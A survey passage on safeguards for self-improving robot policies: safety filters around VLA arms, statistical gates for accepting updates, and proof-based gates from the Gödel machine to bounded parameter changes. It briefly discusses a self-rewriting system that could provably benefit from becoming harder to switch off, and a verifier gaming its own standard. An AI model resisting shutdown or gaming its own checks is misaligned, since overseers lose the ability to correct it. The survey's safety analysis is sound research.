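In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested a filter of this kind around π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, without retraining the model. A vision-language model names an object that the arm should not touch, and the system uses a depth camera to place a rough egg shape around it. Five more egg shapes cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, because the forearm can knock over a glass even when the gripper is clear of it. The filter calculates each correction in about 2 milliseconds.

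In simulations where most hazards moved, the share of runs with a collision fell from 66% to 27%, and the share that completed the task without a collision rose from 29% to 50%. A physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute easily to chance.

Three touches in 16 is a lot for a method that mathematically guarantees none. The guarantee assumes a fixed hazard and an exactly measured shape, and Agarwal had neither. The software updated the hazard's position every quarter of a second, during which the simulated objects could move more than a centimetre, and the elbow and upper arm had no protection. Another weakness is easier to fix. When the filter could find no allowed command, the software logged the problem and sent the policy's original command to the motors, when it should have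 switched to a backup controller.

Researchers have also tried barrier functions on humanoids. *SHIELD* (2025) adds a filter to a learned walking controller on the Unitree G1, where the filter avoided collisions better than a simpler one. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes experiments on a humanoid called TOCABI, including balancing on one leg, keeping both hands inside a permitted space during tai chi movements, and avoiding obstacles while a person steers the robot remotely.

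These filters differ in the strength of their guarantees. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes methods that guarantee a robot will respect a limit, methods that guarantee it with a stated probability, and methods that only encourage it. *SHIELD* gives a probabilistic guarantee, while Agarwal calls the drop in collisions an empirical result and claims no guarantee for the deployed arm. Brunke and colleagues point out that any guarantee can come only from the assumptions that engineers built into the problem.

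### A longer gripper

Suppose the owner of the robot arm fits a gripper 0.15 m longer to reach a high shelf, and nobody updates the length in the filter's settings. When the filter calculates a distance of 0.5 m to the person, the true distance is 0.35 m. The filter permits 0.4 m/s, although the safe speed at the true distance is 2 × (0.35 − 0.3) = 0.1 m/s.

If the gripper continues at the highest speed the filter allows, it crosses the real 0.3 m limit about 0.14 seconds later, still moving at 0.3 m/s, and stops only 0.15 m from the person. Nothing in the filter's log would look wrong, because every calculated distance stayed above 0.3 m.

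Here, replacing the gripper undoes a safeguard even though the formula and the software that solves it are still correct. Luo and colleagues mention the same change as one that can undo what a robot has learned. A robot could also cause this problem without any change to its hardware if it learned to pick up a ladle to reach further and saved this as a skill, because the ladle would in effect lengthen its arm.

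### What each safeguard must know in advance

Reachability analysis and logical shields are two other ways to screen a policy's commands. Reachability analysis starts from a model of how the robot moves and a bound on disturbances such as pushes or slippery ground. It then calculates every state the robot could reach, or every state from which it could still avoid danger under any disturbance within that bound. Phan and colleagues list reachability analysis as one way to decide when the backup should take over. The calculation requires a great deal of computation for a robot with many joints.

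A logical shield enforces rules such as "never open the gripper while it is above a person". Engineers write the rule in a formal language, and software works out which actions could lead to breaking it. Phan and colleagues note that this approach suits systems with a finite number of states and actions. For an arm that moves continuously, engineers first have to divide its positions into a finite list, and how well the shield protects people depends on how closely that list matches the real arm.

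| Safeguard | What engineers must know in advance | An update that can invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup controller | The states from which it can keep the robot safe | A heavier tool that lengthens the braking distance |
| Barrier function | A formula for the safe set, and how each command changes it | A longer gripper, or commands in new units |
| Reachability analysis | A model of the robot's motion and a bound on disturbances | A new task on ground more slippery than the bound allows |
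| Logical shield | A finite list of states and actions, with the effects of each action | A new skill that the list does not contain |

Retraining the policy can break some of these assumptions even when the robot's body stays the same, for example when the safety filter relies on the policy for perception. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by the VLA's own attention, meaning the parts of an image the network weights most heavily. The filter then needs no separate detector, but an update to the VLA could shift its attention. The filter might then lose track of the hazard at the same moment as the policy. Monitors that predict failures from a policy's internal signals have a similar weakness, and Zhou and colleagues recommend recalibrating them with data from the updated system.

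A filter's safety can also depend on how the policy moves the robot. *SHIELD* learns how the walking controller departs from a simplified model of walking and uses the difference to predict where the robot will go. Retraining the controller changes how the robot responds to the same command, so the old predictions may be wrong. An updated policy can also lead the robot into places that the old one avoided. With Agarwal's filter, an arm that worked more often in tight spots might more often have no allowed command, and so carry out more unfiltered commands.

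Zhou and colleagues therefore want engineers to test the policy, sensors, command interface, monitor and backup together after an update, including whether the backup can recover from the state in which it receives control. Some of these checks are quick. A person with a tape measure could find the missing 0.15 m in a minute by comparing the real distance from the gripper to a dummy with the distance in the filter's log. Other checks require repeating the braking tests. Engineers would still need to do this work if they proved an update safe before adopting it, because the proof would use the same wrong gripper length.

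### When corrections hide a worsening policy

Suppose that one version of a policy behind a filter commands too high a speed in 1 of every 100 movements near people, and the next version does so in 30 of every 100. Neither ever comes too close to people, and the newer version may well finish more tasks because it always moves as fast as the filter permits. Anyone comparing them by collisions and completed tasks would choose the newer one. But once the owner fits the longer gripper, the older version occasionally comes too close, and the newer one does so much more often.

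An experiment by Phan and colleagues shows how training can produce such a policy. They trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum, and whenever a controller proposed an unrecoverable command, they replaced it with a safe one and trained on the replacement. When they tested these controllers alone, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable command, because the controllers had seen only safe commands in training and never learned that the others were bad. Controllers that instead received a penalty for each unrecoverable command they proposed had no such runs. The censored critic in *TORL-VLA* similarly penalises the action that made a human takeover necessary.

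However, learning from a backup's commands is not always harmful. In *Real-DRL*, the learned controller trains on the backup's commands as well as its own, and when Mao and colleagues switched off the backup in the twentieth episode, the real robot walked safely without it. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) prefers retraining on the backup's commands because this needs no simulator. The outcome seems to depend on whether the policy also gets some signal about its own bad proposals. *CBF-RL* (2025) warns that a policy behind a permanent filter may never learn the limit, and combines a filter during training with a reward for safe behaviour. A humanoid trained this way climbed stairs without a filter.

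A robot working near people should keep the filter even after its policy has learned a limit, because the next update can undo that learning. Engineers could test each new version in the same set of situations and record how often the filter changes a command, and by how much. A rise would be a warning even if nothing had gone wrong yet. A fall is harder to interpret because, as Zhou and colleagues observe, someone may have raised the alarm threshold to get fewer interventions.

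The most direct test is to run the policy without its safeguard. Phan and colleagues could do this freely in simulation, and Mao and colleagues could do it with a robot dog in a laboratory. Nobody should do it with a robot arm in an occupied kitchen, so engineers there have to simulate the rejected commands or test with a dummy.

### Harms that do not fit a formula

Safety filters and backup controllers are the right tools for preventing bodily harm when engineers can express the danger as a limit on distance, speed, force or balance. They react in milliseconds, don't rely on a person staying alert, and can protect people during and after training.

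They protect only against the dangers that the engineers specified. A filter that keeps a gripper 0.3 m from a person will not stop it from pouring hot coffee onto their lap from 0.4 m. A minimum distance is also useless for a robot that helps someone out of bed, since the task requires touch. Agarwal acknowledges that such tasks need more than a forbidden zone. Even the choice of 0.3 m means weighing one person's needs against another's, because a larger distance is safer for a passer-by but makes the robot less useful to someone who needs close help.

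Some researchers try to extend filters to harms that are hard to express in equations. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses a barrier function learned from data, inside a world model, to stop a real robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag. Without a filter, the policy lifted and spilled the bag every time. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) accepts limits written in words. In a block-stacking task, its filter usually steered the arm to the specified block, although the arm completed the whole stack much less often. Both approaches let filters address more kinds of harm, but the barrier function h is then a learned network. Engineers can't check it as they would a braking distance, and it may need retraining whenever the robot meets new objects.

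A formula of this kind cannot capture most of the other concerns. A filter does nothing for the worker whose job the robot takes or the person who has grown attached to it. It can add to the privacy problem, since keeping the arm away from people requires a camera to monitor them constantly. It could also protect people unequally if the detector recognises a standing adult more reliably than a child or somebody in a wheelchair. It offers some help with responsibility, because an investigator could use a log of proposed and executed commands to see whether the policy or the filter failed.

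A safety filter can limit the human operator's authority as well as the machine. In the TOCABI experiments, the filter corrected a human operator's commands to keep the robot clear of obstacles. This protects bystanders from a careless operator. But if the filter has the wrong gripper length, the operator may see a danger and steer away from it while the filter pushes the arm back. An emergency stop that works independently of the filter would resolve this conflict for an arm bolted to a table, but not for a humanoid that falls over when it loses power.

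## Adopting an update only after trials: statistical gates

A safety filter limits what a policy can do, but somebody still has to decide whether a retrained policy should replace the one already running. One way is to test both and adopt the new one only if the trials give strong enough evidence that it is better. Luo and colleagues state this rule using J, the measure of success introduced earlier. A confidence-based gate accepts a candidate L′ in place of the current policy L only when a lower confidence bound on J(L′) − J(L) is above zero.

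A lower confidence bound is a cautious estimate of an update's gain. At the 95% level, it exceeds the true gain in only about 5% of experiments, so an update that is no better than the old version passes at most about one time in twenty.

### A five-point gain in 100 trials and in 1,000

Suppose the robot arm grasps the cup in 80 of 100 trials under its old policy and in 85 of 100 under the new one. If p and p′ are the two success rates and n is the number of trials of each version, a standard approximation is

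bound = (p′ − p) − 1.645 × √[p(1 − p)/n + p′(1 − p′)/n]

where 1.645 is the multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound. The square root is 0.054, so the bound is 0.05 − 0.088 = −0.038, or about −4 points. The new policy could plausibly be worse than the old one, and the gate rejects it. If the same rates come from 1,000 trials of each version, the square root shrinks to 0.017 and the bound rises to about +2 points, so the gate accepts.

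The gate also rejects some good updates. If the new policy is five points better, a test with 100 trials per version would accept it only about a quarter of the time. A test with 1,000 trials per version would accept it about 90% of the time, but at two minutes per trial, the test would occupy the arm for 67 hours.

### Algorithms that may return nothing

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, developed an early version of this rule for reinforcement learning from recorded data. The user chooses a minimum level of performance and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy that falls below the minimum with probability at most δ. If the minimum is the current policy's performance, the chance that an update makes performance worse is at most δ. They tested the algorithm on a grid of 16 squares, a standard simulated driving problem and data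 from digital marketing, but not on robots.

Thomas et al. (2019) published the Seldonian framework in *Science*, under the title *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*. It lets users define the behaviour they want to limit, even if that behaviour is unrelated to average performance. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts, gives the steps. The algorithm splits its data in two, uses the first part to pick one candidate, and tests that candidate on the second part, called the safety data. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

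The split between selection data and test data is needed because the candidate that looks best on some data does so partly by luck, and the same luck would help it pass a test on that data. For a robot, "No Solution Found" means keeping the old policy, which is safe only if the old policy is safe. Otherwise, the robot should stop work.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) applied confidence bounds to robots that learn from demonstrations. Its method uses a small number of trials to calculate a worst-case bound on a policy's success in a new environment, and the researchers used it on a physical robot. The method assesses one policy at a time, but a gate has to compare the updated policy with the current one.

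### Three gates tested in 2026

The choice of bound can determine whether a robot learns at all. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, simulated a machine that learns to push ten kinds of object, one after another. To be adopted, an update had to gain at least 5 points on the new task and lose no more than 5 on any old one. They tested this by running the old and new policies in pairs from the same starting positions.

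One gate uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that relies only on each pair's difference lying between −1 and 1. In an example with three comparisons, this gate needs 4,229 pairs per comparison, even if the two policies do equally well in every pair. The other gate counts how often the two policies get different results. If the results never differ, 117 pairs are enough to show that the update has preserved an old skill.

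In 32 runs of eight updates each, the Hoeffding gate admitted none of the 256 updates, whether it used 2,000 or 20,000 trials per decision. The paired gate admitted 81 with 2,000 trials and 229 with 20,000. Neither gate admitted an update that broke the rules.

However, when each gate's decisions shaped what the machine learned next, the paired gate (at 2,000 trials) ended with 59.6% success across the ten tasks. A learner without a gate reached 100%, because it kept practising old demonstrations alongside new ones and so forgot nothing. Another ungated learner, trained only on the newest task, ended at 28.1%. In this case, a better training method protected old skills without the trials a gate requires. Ma and Wu deliberately made the simulation simple, with one push per trial and an easy way to learn each task without disturbing the others, so a VLA may well forget more.

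In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a cruder gate. A general coding agent controls a simulated arm using screenshots, and a second agent revises the harness, the prompts, tools and control rules that connect the first agent to the arm. Under the champion–challenger rule, a revision replaces the current harness only if it succeeds in more of the same fixed test cases. With 100 cases per round, 8 of 30 revisions passed, and success on separate tasks rose from 51% to 67%. When the team accepted every revision, success on the training cases rose from 42% to 47% and then fell to 34% by the eighth round.

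This rule has no confidence bound, so one extra success is enough. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of self-improving software agents, calculates that a "higher score wins" rule accepts a candidate identical to the current version almost half the time. The overall gain is better supported than the single decisions. Applying the formula above to 51 and 67 successes out of 100 gives a bound of about +5 points. But among the 20 revised harnesses that Wei and colleagues tested on separate tasks, the promoted ones averaged 54.0% and the rejected ones 50.9%, so passing the gate said little about the quality of a particular revision. (These include campaigns with as few as five cases per round.)

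The third study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, retrains the policy itself. In their system, Robo-COP, a language model directs the robot by calling either scripted movements or a VLA. The robot collects the successful parts of its own work, retrains the VLA on them and tries out the candidate during up to 25 ordinary attempts at the task. The system then adopts the candidate if it meets three conditions:

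- The robot's success at the whole task is no more than 10 points below its recent level.
- Each skill that an earlier update added works no more than 10 points less often.
- A language model confirms, from the records, that the skills the update was meant to improve did work.

Robo-COP's gate rejected 5 of 12 candidate updates. The system averaged 73.8% success on ten simulated tasks, compared with 65.8% for a version that retrained every 30 attempts and adopted every result. Robo-COP also chooses when to retrain, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the gate. More direct evidence comes from the four tasks on which the gate rejected the first candidate. On three of them, the version that adopted every result did worse than one that never retrained the VLA.

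Robo-COP's thresholds have no confidence bound either. If recent success was 70%, a candidate with a true success rate of 50% would still reach the required 60% in 25 attempts about one time in five, although the other conditions might reject it. The trials on a real arm used just 10 attempts per decision. One adopted update raised success from 7 to 14 out of 20, and on another task the gate rejected the candidate and success stayed at 8 out of 20.

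### How risk adds up over many updates

A self-improving robot goes through its gate repeatedly, so even a 5% chance of error per update adds up. By the union bound, the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is kδ after k updates at level δ. For 20 weekly updates at 5%, the sum is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 64% in the worst case, where every candidate is just bad enough that the gate should reject it.

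*Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper, which gave the limit on the probability of error over k rounds as 2δ instead of kδ. It adds that, because the rounds share training data, nobody had shown whether the slightly lower limit for independent errors applies.

The remedy is to fix a total error budget, δ, and divide it among the updates. If the number of updates is unknown, update number k can receive 6δ/(π²k²), since these shares never add up to more than δ. Ma and Wu use this formula. With a total budget of 5%, the allowed probability of error is 3% for the first update and only 0.03% for the tenth. Accepting the arm's improvement from 80% to 85% would then require about 400 trials per version at the first update and about 1,350 at the tenth. A robot limited to a fixed number of trials per week will eventually have too few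 to prove a gain of that size.

### Why a used test is weaker evidence

These calculations assume fresh trials every time. If ten candidates all have a true success rate of 80% and engineers test each one 100 times, the highest score will typically be about 86%. This overestimate is called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) warns that picking the best of several candidates before a test, or reusing test items over successive rounds, voids the test's guarantee.

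In smaller experiments by Wei and colleagues, 30 rounds of revision using the same ten cases raised the score on those cases from 30% to 70%, but success on separate tasks rose only from 51% to 54%. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026), a study of software agents, tested successive updates on partly overlapping data, so the formal guarantee did not apply. A rerun without the overlap produced an error rate of 4.8%, against a target of 5%.

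Trials also provide less evidence when they resemble each other. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a judge that wrongly passed four runs, all of the same task. The upper bound on the judge's error rate was 0.20 when calculated by counting runs, but about 0.37 when calculated by counting tasks. Wei and colleagues' 100 separate cases were ten tasks with ten starting positions each, so the +5 points calculated above is probably too generous.

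Engineers can keep some tests out of the loop. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), a design for improving robot policies automatically, adopts a candidate immediately only if its gain is at least 1.5 times the margin of error. A smaller gain has to pass a second, paired comparison. The design also allows for a final test that stays locked until the whole process ends. (All of this assumes that someone or something judges each trial correctly, which becomes a problem of its own when coding agents retrain robots.)

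### A better average can hide a lost skill

Robo-COP's success rate averaged 9 points higher than that of the version with a frozen VLA, but it was lower on five of the ten tasks. Robo-COP scored 72% on taking bananas out of a bin and 76% on picking out the biggest fruit, while the frozen version scored 90% on both. More than half of the average gain came from one block-sorting task, on which the frozen version scored only 6%. Each figure comes from one learning run and 50 tests, so some of the losses may be due to chance. Still, an owner who uses the robot mainly for fruit would probably prefer the frozen version, despite its lower average.

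A regression check compares the versions task by task, or trial by trial. *RegHarness* (2026) reports such a comparison for a robot agent that solved 158 of 180 simulated trials, while a rival system solved 71. The agent failed only 3 of the 71 trials that the rival had solved. Luo and colleagues describe a stricter protocol, RegenHarness, in which a candidate update must pass chosen regression checks and improve a measure that engineers named in advance. The software that proposes updates cannot weaken this rule.

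The version engineers compare an update against also matters. Suppose a skill's success rate rises from 30% to 90% and a later update cuts it to 26%. Ma and Wu point out that a check against the original policy, with a tolerance of 5 points, would accept that update. Checking only against the latest version could allow ten updates that each lose 5 points, taking a skill from 90% to 40%. Ma and Wu therefore keep a reference policy for each skill and replace it only when the trials show that the new policy is at least as good.

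Like other tests of a filtered robot, regression checks can miss a policy's loss of learned caution when the filter hides it. *Masked Erosion* describes this kind of loss in software agents with overlapping safeguards.

### Three hundred trials without an injury

Suppose a new policy completes 300 trials and nobody gets hurt. The highest injury rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

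1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. A household robot that makes 100 movements near people every day could then injure someone daily. To bring the limit down to one injury in 100,000 movements, engineers would need about 300,000 trials without an injury. At one trial a minute, day and night, that takes seven months, and the next update would require a new count unless somebody could show that the old evidence still applied.

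A gate based on success rates is therefore poorly suited to preventing rare injuries. Engineers can instead measure more frequent warning signs, such as excessive force or movements that the filter had to correct, but someone has to show that these signs predict injuries.

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026), a candidate passes only if an upper bound on its failure probability, calculated from samples, stays below a set limit. But this bound is only as reliable as the model that produces the samples. In a separate experiment, Ma and Wu searched for good actions using a learned model that omitted a curve in the true physics. After 256 tries, the model overestimated the chosen action's success rate by about 41 percentage points. Drawing fresh samples from the same model did not help, because every sample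 contained the same error.

### Responsibility, fairness and the people near the trials

If an updated arm scalds someone, a gate's records can show which versions the maker compared, in which trials, and how much loss it was prepared to tolerate. An investigator can then ask who chose a 10-point tolerance and why. But the maker could also use a passed test as an excuse, citing thousands of successful grasps from trials that never measured the danger of hot liquid.

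Averages can hide unequal treatment as well as a lost skill. Suppose one member of a household gives 90% of the instructions and another, with a different accent, gives 10%. An update raises the robot's success rate from 80% to 90% for the first person and lowers it from 80% to 50% for the second. Overall success rises to 86%, and with 1,000 trials of each version the update passes the gate. The Seldonian researchers at UMass found a similar problem in software that predicted university grades from the data of 43,303 students: its average error differed between men and women.

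A Seldonian gate could require that neither person loses more than a stated amount, which makes a choice about fairness explicit. But the second person supplies only 100 of the 1,000 trials, so the evidence about them is much weaker. The error budget must also be split among all the groups, so adding a group leaves a smaller share for each. People the robot sees least often are therefore the hardest to protect with statistics.

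The trials are themselves dangerous. Getting better evidence means running an unproven policy more often, and Zhou and colleagues note that physical trials can harm people who share the workspace. Robo-COP tests its candidates during the robot's normal work, so in a home the family would become test subjects, whether or not they had agreed. Luo and colleagues recommend software tests first, then guarded physical trials within stated limits. Robo-COP can abandon a candidate that keeps failing after five attempts, but it never adopts one early. This asymmetry is sensible because adopting a candidate as soon as its results look good would favour lucky ones.

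In some cases, engineers may be able to skip part of this testing. Ma and Wu observe that engineers would not need to test the robot's old skills if they could prove that an update cannot change its old behaviour.

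## Adopting an update only with a proof: from the Gödel machine to verified parameter changes

If engineers could prove that an update keeps the arm clear of people, they would not need to observe hundreds of thousands of movements without an injury, and they could reject a bad update before the arm moved. But a proof needs an exact description of the robot and its surroundings, which is hard to give for a kitchen.

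### A program that rewrites itself only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an extreme form of this idea. A Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which produces pairs of a proposed rewrite and a proof until it finds a proof of this statement:

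expected future reward after this rewrite > expected future reward if the code stays as it is

The machine then carries out the rewrite. The right-hand side includes whatever the machine could gain by searching for longer, so it does not adopt a small improvement when continuing to search would be worth more. A rewrite can also replace the proof searcher, so the design allows recursive self-improvement but requires a proof before each rewrite.

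Every proof starts from axioms, the statements the machine takes as given. They describe its hardware, its initial code, the rewards (such as a penalty when a robot bumps into an obstacle) and whatever its designers know about the environment. Suppose a rewrite would make the robot arm reach for the cup 10% faster. To prove that the rewrite is useful, the machine has to work out how often the faster grasp will fail, which depends on how slippery the cup is, how worn the gripper is and whether a child reaches for the cup at the same moment. Nobody has axioms for all of this. If the designers allow for a very wide range of environments instead, the searcher will probably never find a proof, and the arm will stay as it is.

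Schmidhuber accepts that the Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, whether its axioms are too weak or it runs out of time or memory. He adds that people could not do much in such cases either. But RECAP roughly doubled a robot's espresso output without any proof about the new policy, which suggests that people can improve a system without one.

A useful rewrite is also not necessarily safe. The machine maximises its reward over the rest of its lifetime, and Schmidhuber's formula allows for actions that extend that lifetime. A rewrite that made a robot harder to switch off could therefore be provably useful, unless the axioms included a large enough penalty for it.

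### Why a proof gate has to miss improvements

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, explain why such a gate is bound to be conservative. They call a gate sound if it never accepts an update that fails to improve the system, and complete if it never rejects one that improves it. A gate can easily be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. But if updates can be arbitrary programs, no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can be both.

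This is because an update could contain a copy of the gate and use it to predict the gate's verdict on the update. It could then perform badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict would be wrong. A gate that accepts only proven improvements never accepts a bad update, so it must reject some good ones, and Moser and colleagues show that it rejects infinitely many.

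This is a worst case, and few robot updates will contain a copy of their own gate. Time limits also remove the paradox, because a program that has to run the whole gate inside itself cannot finish before the test ends. But they allow a more ordinary problem. Suppose a robot can do all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. The first update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. Its score rises to 1, but it can now do only nine tasks. After five such updates it scores 5 and can do only those five tasks. Each update passed the gate because it did raise the timed score. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

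An update may also change the gate itself. Zhou and colleagues point out that such changes need protected evaluation too, because a verifier that judged its own changes could learn to satisfy its own standard without improving.

### Many small changes instead of a proof

Schmidhuber later worked with Bas Steunebrink and Kristinn Thórisson on an approach that needs no proofs. Steunebrink's (2017) talk at an AI safety workshop, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out five requirements for a self-modification: it should be fine-grained, add to what is there rather than overwrite it, remain tentative, be rated over time, and be reversible. The system then gathers evidence for a change from experience after making it.

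The conference was discussing a draft principle requiring AI systems that modify their own algorithms to preserve "verifiable safety of the full new system". Steunebrink called this approach wrong and unsafe. He argued that the system has to learn how chains of actions and events lead to a violation, and that people have to keep teaching and testing it as it grows. This objection is strongest in an open world such as a home, where the robot keeps encountering things that no axiom describes.

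For the arm, a small change might be a new way of gripping wet cups, which the robot stores next to the old one and deletes if it keeps failing. This works for a library of skills but is much harder with a neural network, because retraining usually changes many weights at once and nobody can identify the part that was added. Trying a change tentatively also means trying it on real cups, near people, so the approach gives up the main advantage of a proof, which is knowing whether a change is acceptable before the robot moves. Steunebrink names one working implementation, AERA, but gives no measurements of how safely it learns.

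### Revising the model and the proof together

As a middle course, engineers can prove the limits on a robot's commands rather than the usefulness of its whole program. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) applies this to robots whose designers are unsure which physical model is right.

Each of their models has four parts: equations for how the machine and its surroundings move, a control program that limits the commands, a safety property, and a software-checked proof that the control program guarantees the property. For a car approaching an obstacle, the proof relies on the gap staying larger than the braking distance, which follows the same formula as the simulated rover's.

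If engineers change only the equations, the old proof no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer therefore wrote transformations that change the equations, the control program and the proof together. One adds a disturbance to the motion, enlarges the safety distances to match and repairs the proof. Another lets a previously stationary obstacle move in a circle and requires the controller to keep clear of the entire circle. A third learns simple equations from recorded data and derives a controller and a proof from them.

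These transformations take a lot of computation, so engineers mostly run them in advance. The working robot starts with the resulting list of candidate models and takes only actions that every model on the list allows. Whenever a model's predictions conflict with what happens, the robot deletes that model. One version of the algorithm also favours safe actions that help distinguish the remaining models.

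Suppose the arm's list has two models, one in which it brakes at 4 m/s² and one in which a heavy load reduces this to 2 m/s². From 1 m/s, the arm would need 12.5 cm to stop under the first model and 25 cm under the second, so at first it has to allow 25 cm. If it then brakes and observes that it slows at 4 m/s², it can delete the second model and allow 12.5 cm, so learning makes it less cautious only after an observation has justified the change.

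Fulton and Platzer's main theorem is that the robot stays safe if its initial list of models includes an accurate one. The robot's observations never contradict that model, so the robot never deletes it, and every action stays within that model's limits. But if the load is heavier than anyone expected and the arm brakes at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 33 cm to stop. Both models then permit a movement that could hit someone, and the robot detects the error only when the arm brakes too late.

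Deleting every model also removes the limits on what the arm does next. The published algorithm permits an action if all remaining models allow it, and when no models remain, every action meets that condition. The robot is therefore unrestricted when it has the least knowledge to act on. The theorem assumes this never happens. A real robot would have to switch to a backup controller when its list of models became empty.

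Engineers can reduce the risk by adding more models to the list, but each one further restricts what the robot can do. The theorem also requires at least one action that every model allows, and there might be no such action if the list covers every conceivable load, floor and pedestrian.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method only in simulation. In a cruise control problem, it had no collisions, and across 1,000 training runs it avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier method. In the other test, a car had to cross an intersection and then deal with a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk. The tests started from lists of candidate models that included the true one. They also translated the safety checks into Python by hand, so the proof did not cover the exact software that ran.

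### Scrivens's theorem about classifiers

Fulton and Platzer's proof covers the limits on a robot's commands and leaves the policy free to change. A gate could instead examine the changed policy. In the March 2026 preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens asks whether any such gate can stay safe forever without stopping improvement.

The argument uses two rates for update number n. The false acceptance rate, δₙ, is the probability that the gate accepts the update if it is unsafe. The true acceptance rate, TPRₙ, is the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens wants a gate to meet two conditions:

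δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

The first condition resembles the total error budget from the union bound, and leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe update. The second means that the gate keeps accepting safe updates indefinitely, so a gate that rejects everything meets only the first.

The theorem concerns classifiers, meaning rules that look at some features of an update and answer yes or no. It assumes that the features of safe and unsafe updates overlap, so that no reading of them guarantees safety. It also assumes that the false acceptance rate shrinks at least as fast as c/nᵖ, where c is a constant and p is greater than 1. Under these assumptions,

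TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

where C and β depend on the amount of overlap, and β is less than 1. As the gate gets stricter about unsafe updates, it also has to turn away more safe ones. Scrivens shows that the TPR values then shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, so no classifier can meet both conditions.

Suppose a gate reduces each update to one score, and the scores of safe and unsafe updates form two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the gate accepts 5% of unsafe updates, it can accept at most 26% of safe ones. At 1% the limit is 9%, and at 0.01% it is 0.3%. If the gate divides a total error budget of 5% among the updates as Ma and Wu do, it will accept on average fewer than one update in total, even if every update the robot ever proposes is safe.

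The theorem has gaps, some of which Scrivens points out. If the false acceptance rate falls more slowly, for instance as 1/(n ln²n), a classifier may be able to meet both conditions. Its practical value would still be limited, because with the same overlap and a total false acceptance budget of 1, the best classifier could accept about 87 safe updates in a million. Scrivens concedes that a classifier may be good enough for a short deployment of perhaps 100 updates.

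A statistical gate can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by running more trials for each successive update. The theorem assumes that the overlap stays roughly the same, but the extra trials reduce it. The gate can then become stricter and still accept clear improvements, as long as the robot has time for the trials. The theorem therefore gives much more reason to distrust a fixed classifier that approves updates without trials than to distrust testing.

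### Accepting only changes within a proven distance

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested the claim on a neural network with 240 parameters, the numbers that training changes. The network steered a simulated robot, reduced to a single moving point, around three circular obstacles. Scrivens changed the parameters at random, and about 19% of the changes left a safe controller safe. Scrivens tried 18 classifiers as gates for these changes.

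All 18 failed. One fixed network accepted 37% of unsafe changes and only 42% of safe ones. A second network, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. Deeper networks classified their training examples perfectly and still let unsafe changes through in the test. (A run of a few hundred steps cannot show that an infinite sum diverges, so the verdicts assume that the error rates would have stayed about the same.)

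The alternative is to accept an update only if it stays close enough to a controller that has already passed a safety check. Let m be the safety margin, the smallest gap between the checked controller's path and any obstacle. Let L be the sensitivity, an upper limit on how far the path can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The gate accepts an update if its distance from the checked controller is less than

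r = m/L

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 240 parameters. An update within r shifts the path by less than L × r = m, so the path cannot reach an obstacle. In the experiment, m was 0.3260 and L was 44.57, which gives r = 0.0073. Scrivens tried 200 random changes within this distance, and all were safe. In a further run, the gate accepted all 500 small updates, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, while simulating the controller again took 410 milliseconds.

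A safe change may not improve the controller's performance. In a separate run, Scrivens searched within the permitted distance for changes that did, and found a gain of about 3%.

### How much of this is a proof?

The formula is sound, but L has to be a true upper limit, and 44.57 is an estimate. Scrivens tried a few hundred changes, measured the largest shift and multiplied it by 2.5. The added margin is sensible, but some untested change could still shift the path further. Scrivens also derived limits that hold with certainty, but they make the permitted distances much smaller.

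| Controller | Basis for L | Permitted distance r |
|---|---|---|
| 240 parameters, run that accepted 500 updates | Estimate | 0.0073 |
| 240 parameters, run with the 3% gain | Estimate | About 0.040 |
| 240 parameters | Proof | 0.0021 |
| 17,408 parameters | Proof | 0.00003 |

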